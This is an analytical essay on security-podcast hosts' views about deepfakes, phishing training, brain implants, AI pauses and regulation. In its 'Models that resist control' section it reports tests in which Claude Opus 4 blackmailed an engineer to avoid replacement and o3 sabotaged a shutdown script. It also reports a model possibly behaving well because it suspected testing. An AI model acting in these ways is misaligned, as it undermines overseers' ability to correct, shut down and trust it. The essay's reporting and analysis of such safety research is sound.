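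Research on how well people spot fakes supports him and Hutchens on this point. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (2024), by Alexander Diel and colleagues, combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%, the score they would get by guessing. For video alone, the figure was 57%. Training and other aids raised accuracy to about 65%, which would still let many fakes through. Most of the studies tested whether people could recognize a fake by examining it, so they don't show whether Carpenter's questions about motive and context work better.

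The closest evidence on that comes from phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a 2025 field study by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of simulated attacks. Employees who had recently finished the annual security course were no less likely to click. The researchers also randomly assigned employees to see either a lesson or only an error page whenever they clicked. The lessons lowered the average click rate by about 2 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1 or 2% of recipients and others around 30%.

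Few employees paid much attention to the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, got a similar result with 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. Neither video lectures nor interactive exercises significantly reduced clicking, although the untrained comparison group was small. Click rates rose from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones, which contained few obvious errors and closely resembled the employees' normal work. This is a problem for the advice to judge a message by its context, since the most effective fakes have a plausible context.

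Hutchens had mocked companies that make staff "click through a training exercise once a year" and hand them a certificate. Both studies support that criticism, but they also weaken his own recommendation. He called updated training "essential", and neither the newer formats nor the tailored lessons made much difference. Neither study taught people about deepfakes, so a course on those could conceivably do better, but the people selling it now have to show that it does. Carpenter has an interest here as chief human risk management strategist at KnowBe4, which supplied the annual course that made no measurable difference in San Diego.

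### Checking through another channel

To prevent wire fraud, Carpenter emphasizes procedure more than alertness. He wants companies to require a second confirmation before they send money, however convincing the video call. If Bob appears on screen and asks John for $10,000, John should walk over to Bob's office or phone him at home. Families can agree on a code word or a question, such as what the secret ingredient is in a grandmother's chili.

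This protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a flaw, so it should keep working as deepfakes improve. The employee has to look up the contact details independently, since a number supplied by the scammer leads back to the scammer. Carpenter argues from how scams work and gives no figures. A tired or intimidated employee can also skip the procedure. Still, contact with headquarters exposed the Arup fraud, and the same contact before the first transfer would probably have saved the firm $25 million.

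Hutchens came close to this advice when he told people to consider a message's origin, but in the CyberArk interview he never recommended calling back. He said he doesn't answer the phone unless he knows who is calling. That habit filters out strangers, but not a scammer who fakes a familiar number and voice.

### Marking and detecting fakes

In principle, people could rely on software instead of their own judgment to identify fake videos. OpenAI put visible watermarks on Sora's videos, along with signed metadata that recorded where each file came from, in a standard format called C2PA. It also maintained search tools that could trace a video back to Sora.

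Carpenter pointed out that anyone can get around metadata by playing a video and recording the screen. The copy may even look more authentic, because it is slightly degraded, like much amateur footage. Criminals can also use open-source generators that add no marks. So although a mark can show that a video is AI-made, a video without one isn't necessarily real.

Detection programs look for traces of AI in the picture or sound itself. Carpenter said most of them were right only about half the time, though he cited no test. He expected detectors to be built into phones and social media platforms, where they might warn that a video has, say, a 40% chance of being synthetic. He worried that people would trust a low score on a fake the detector had never learned to recognize. A detector would also miss a genuine photograph that someone had cropped to mislead.

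Hutchens has urged defenders to use AI because attackers do. For deepfakes, AI detection makes most sense as a prompt for a second check, since a detector that is often wrong shouldn't approve payments. Countering the liar's dividend, where people dismiss real recordings as fake, instead requires a way to prove that a recording is real. C2PA can help because it lets a camera sign footage as it films, but only if the signature is still intact when someone disputes the recording.

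## Adapting to AI, slowing it and controlling it

Calling back and signing footage help people live with AI-made fakes. In the show's second episode, months before Noe joined, Hutchens asked the more basic question of whether people who want to keep their jobs can refuse a new technology at all.

### The occupational imperative

Hutchens begins *Resistance is Futile* with the Borg, the villains of the 1996 film *Star Trek: First Contact*. The Borg implant machinery in other species, absorb their minds into a collective, and tell anyone who fights back that resistance is futile. Hutchens sees a milder version of this in what he calls the occupational imperative, the pressure to adopt each new technology or lose one's place.

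Competition pushes businesses and workers to adopt new technology without anyone ordering them to. Customers barely notice a business without email or a website, and a worker who can't use such tools won't find a job. In 2023 nearly all the companies Hutchens advised were asking how to fit AI into their operations. People on social media were repeating the slogan that AI wouldn't replace workers but a person using AI would.

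Hutchens worries about the precedent set when people went along with computers, the internet, mobile phones and social media. He blames social media and the AI behind it for political polarization, mental health problems and mass collection of personal data, and he thinks society is only beginning to understand the damage. Most people now rely on these systems, which makes them hard to give up.

Hutchens then follows the trend to brain implants. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had just received American approval for human trials. In a 2016 interview that Hutchens played on the show, Musk said that phones had already made people cyborgs. But typing with two thumbs was far too slow, he said, and a direct link between brain and computer would remove the delay. Hutchens objects that the machine's answers would then seem like the user's own thoughts. People can check a chatbot's answer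 because they know where it came from. With an implant, the system's biases and false beliefs would become the user's, and an outage might feel like a psychotic episode. Workers who refused the implant would still lose out to those who accepted it.

The argument is strong for email but weak for brain implants, which people can't try for a week and put away like a phone. To create the same pressure, an implant would have to outperform a good phone or headset by enough to justify surgery, and Hutchens gives no reason to think it would. Some technologists now make the same prediction and welcome it. D. Scott Phoenix told the TED 2026 conference that "someone you work with will get it first" and that holdouts would give in, as they did with smartphones. The article reporting the talk, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), casts doubt on the idea that any such merger is imminent.

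Hutchens advises people to adapt to AI. In Ciappelli's *Keeping Up With Technology and Societal Impacts of Generative AI*, an interview from autumn 2023, he said that people who learned to use AI would benefit tremendously and others would fall behind, so education would have to continue throughout life. This is consistent with his warning, since a worker who is alone in refusing to use AI loses their job without slowing anything down. But adapting may not be enough. The news items for a 2025 episode included a risk expert's remark that learning to code now helps a person's job prospects about as much as a face tattoo.

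### Noe's case for implants

Noe has chosen to go further than Hutchens's office workers. In CyberArk's *Transhumanism* (2022), he traced the term "transhuman" to the biologist Julian Huxley. The notes to The Cyber Cognition Podcast's February 2025 episode *Transhumanism* define transhumanism as the belief that embracing technology will be "essential in the future ascension of humanity."

His own chips are modest by comparison. Most have no battery and do nothing until a reader powers them. Some can unlock his office and hold the key to his cryptocurrency, and a magnet in one fingertip lets him feel electromagnetic fields. Other chips are for authorized attacks. If someone hands Noe a phone, a chip in his hand can prompt it to open a malicious link, and a guard who searches him afterwards will find no suspicious equipment. *Human Hacked* (Noe, 2024) covers defenses against implants as well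 as their uses.

Noe's best argument for implants concerns identity. In CyberArk's *Identity Reinvention* (2024), he said that with deepfakes and printed fingerprints, an impostor could copy anything that identifies a person. He pointed out that his interviewer had no way of knowing whether he was the real Len Noe. People might one day scan a chip in their arm before joining a call. A chip that performs cryptographic checks would be harder to fake than a face, but so is a security key on a keyring. The implant's main advantage over the key is that it's hard to lose, but replacing it requires surgery.

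Noe openly acknowledges the drawbacks of his implants. He can't have an MRI scan, and the body-modification artists who insert the chips can't legally give anesthetic. When one hand swelled up after a procedure, the doctors he saw wanted to operate immediately. Because his simpler chips respond to any reader that comes close enough, he wears gloves lined with signal-blocking fabric at hacker conferences. He also warns that anyone who joins their body to a device, including a patient with a medical implant, inherits its security flaws. Hutchens had made a similar point about inheriting a machine's biases.

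The two men differ in attitude. Hutchens feared that people might lose some of their humanity through repeated compliance, and he signed off from "the last bastion of the human resistance." Noe told CyberArk that implants would keep advancing "whether we, as security professionals, want it to or not," and that defenders should prepare. But there is no record of a dispute between them. The notes to ITSPmagazine's episode *Transhumanism*, Noe's first appearance on the show, say that humanity will "inevitably merge with technology" and that the episode will discuss the dangers.

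Noe rejects the fear that everyone will be forced to have a chip. He recalled the uproar in 2017 when a Wisconsin company offered its staff implants for clocking in. But Hutchens's argument depends only on competition between workers, not on force. Noe could have answered it better by pointing out that the Wisconsin chip did little that an ordinary badge couldn't, so employees who declined it gave up no advantage.

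### Models that resist control

Hutchens and Noe discussed alignment research on the most advanced models in *Bots Behaving Badly*, the June 30, 2025 episode of The Cyber Cognition Podcast. The episode notes link to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (its report on how the model performed in testing) and to a news story about OpenAI's o3 model not shutting down when told to.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair, though Anthropic had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement. The o3 story came from Palisade Research, which gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Sometimes o3 sabotaged the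 shutdown script, in a few runs even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This may have come from training that rewards models for finishing tasks, which they can't do once shut down, rather than from a desire to survive.

In late 2023 Hutchens had said that most fears of AI becoming conscious and turning on humanity came from a profound misunderstanding of the technology. The tests are consistent with his view but make it less reassuring, because a model can block a shutdown without being conscious. He had also told Ciappelli that a joke job advertisement for a "kill switch engineer" had some validity, because malware that copies itself between machines survives when someone unplugs the first one. In April 2024 he told CyberArk that companies faced risks from AI's own unreliability as well as from attackers, and recommended published safety frameworks such as the one from the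 US standards agency NIST.

In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported much less misbehavior than in earlier models. But the model sometimes said during the tests that it thought it was being tested, and it may have behaved well partly for that reason. Alignment was still unsolved in late 2026, when Anthropic delayed training a new model partly to improve alignment.

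Hutchens joked to Ciappelli that futurists had always imagined AI escaping from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whereas developers had just connected it to the internet. The tests of Claude Opus 4 and o3 took place in controlled settings, but companies connect models like them to real email accounts and files.

### Whether a pause is possible

When Ciappelli asked him in 2023 whether AI development should pause, Hutchens told ITSPmagazine he would be "all for it" if it were feasible. He didn't think it was, because some developers would carry on regardless and the technology was already out.

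This argument treats a pause as all or nothing. A company or country with a lead can slow down for a while without falling behind, and it may persuade others to join. If everyone waits for someone else to go first, that waiting is the only thing that makes a pause impossible.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development without stopping it. He wrote that AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision.

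In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

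Amodei still rejects a full pause. Like Hutchens, he thinks a pause is infeasible, but he also thinks it is undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). They think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as competition allowed. Hutchens also told Ciappelli that global partnerships were important, but he found such solutions close to unrealistic.

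Hutchens was right that a general pause would be hard to get, and three years later there still hasn't been one. But he assumed too quickly that lesser measures weren't worth discussing. Even Lifland, who wants far more, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction.

### Who should have access

Hutchens thought somebody was going to have powerful AI, so he preferred that the public have it too. He called public access the "lesser of two evils," the other being control by a few technology companies or governments. He expected more pressure to reduce the technology's risks if more people were looking at it.

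Sean Martin replied that he was afraid of AI in the hands of the public, corporations and governments, because people's intentions differ. Hutchens conceded the point and gave the example of ChaosGPT, an autonomous chatbot that someone had given the goal of destroying the world to see what would happen, though it lacked the means to do so.

His own book supplies a stronger objection, since scammers can use whatever the public can. Czybik and colleagues ran their phishing experiment on freely downloadable models, which a company can't recall the way it can close a criminal's chatbot account. Hutchens also didn't clearly distinguish using a model from being able to inspect it. Millions of people can use ChatGPT without seeing how it works. Outsiders can examine a model if they can download its weights, but they can also remove its safeguards. His argument from visibility therefore favors releasing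 weights, the form of openness that makes misuse hardest to stop.

Chinese open models also complicate his choice between the public and a few companies or governments. In February 2025 the hosts discussed how quickly Americans had adopted DeepSeek and its effect on the AI race, according to the notes on Audible. DeepSeek's models avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, so a model that anyone can download can still reflect one government's control.

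### Rules, regulators and moving abroad

Hutchens told Ciappelli that lawmakers couldn't regulate AI's technical details, because the details would be out of date before a bill passed. He thought an agency with general oversight would work better.

An agency can adapt, but it needs experts, and the companies it oversees can usually pay them more. It may come to rely on those companies for information and adopt their view of what is safe. A broad mandate is also vulnerable to legal challenge in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

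California and New York have since written laws that don't go out of date so quickly, because the requirements don't depend on how a particular model works. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

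Hutchens's agency makes more sense for the rules Amodei now wants Congress to pass. These rules, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to keep AI from improving itself in a runaway loop. Congress can require a speed limit, but someone with technical knowledge has to decide how to measure the speed and keep revising the measure.

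Hutchens also feared that strict rules would put American businesses at a disadvantage and lead them to move abroad, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. He compared it to finance companies moving to the Cayman Islands. But an AI developer needs data centers and scarce researchers, which are much harder to move than a registered address. A law can also apply to every company that sells in a market, wherever the company is based, as the European Union's AI Act does.

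Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed in San Francisco under California's law, but this is only weak evidence against Hutchens, because he was talking about strict regulation and the California and New York laws are fairly light. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, which is too little to justify moving.
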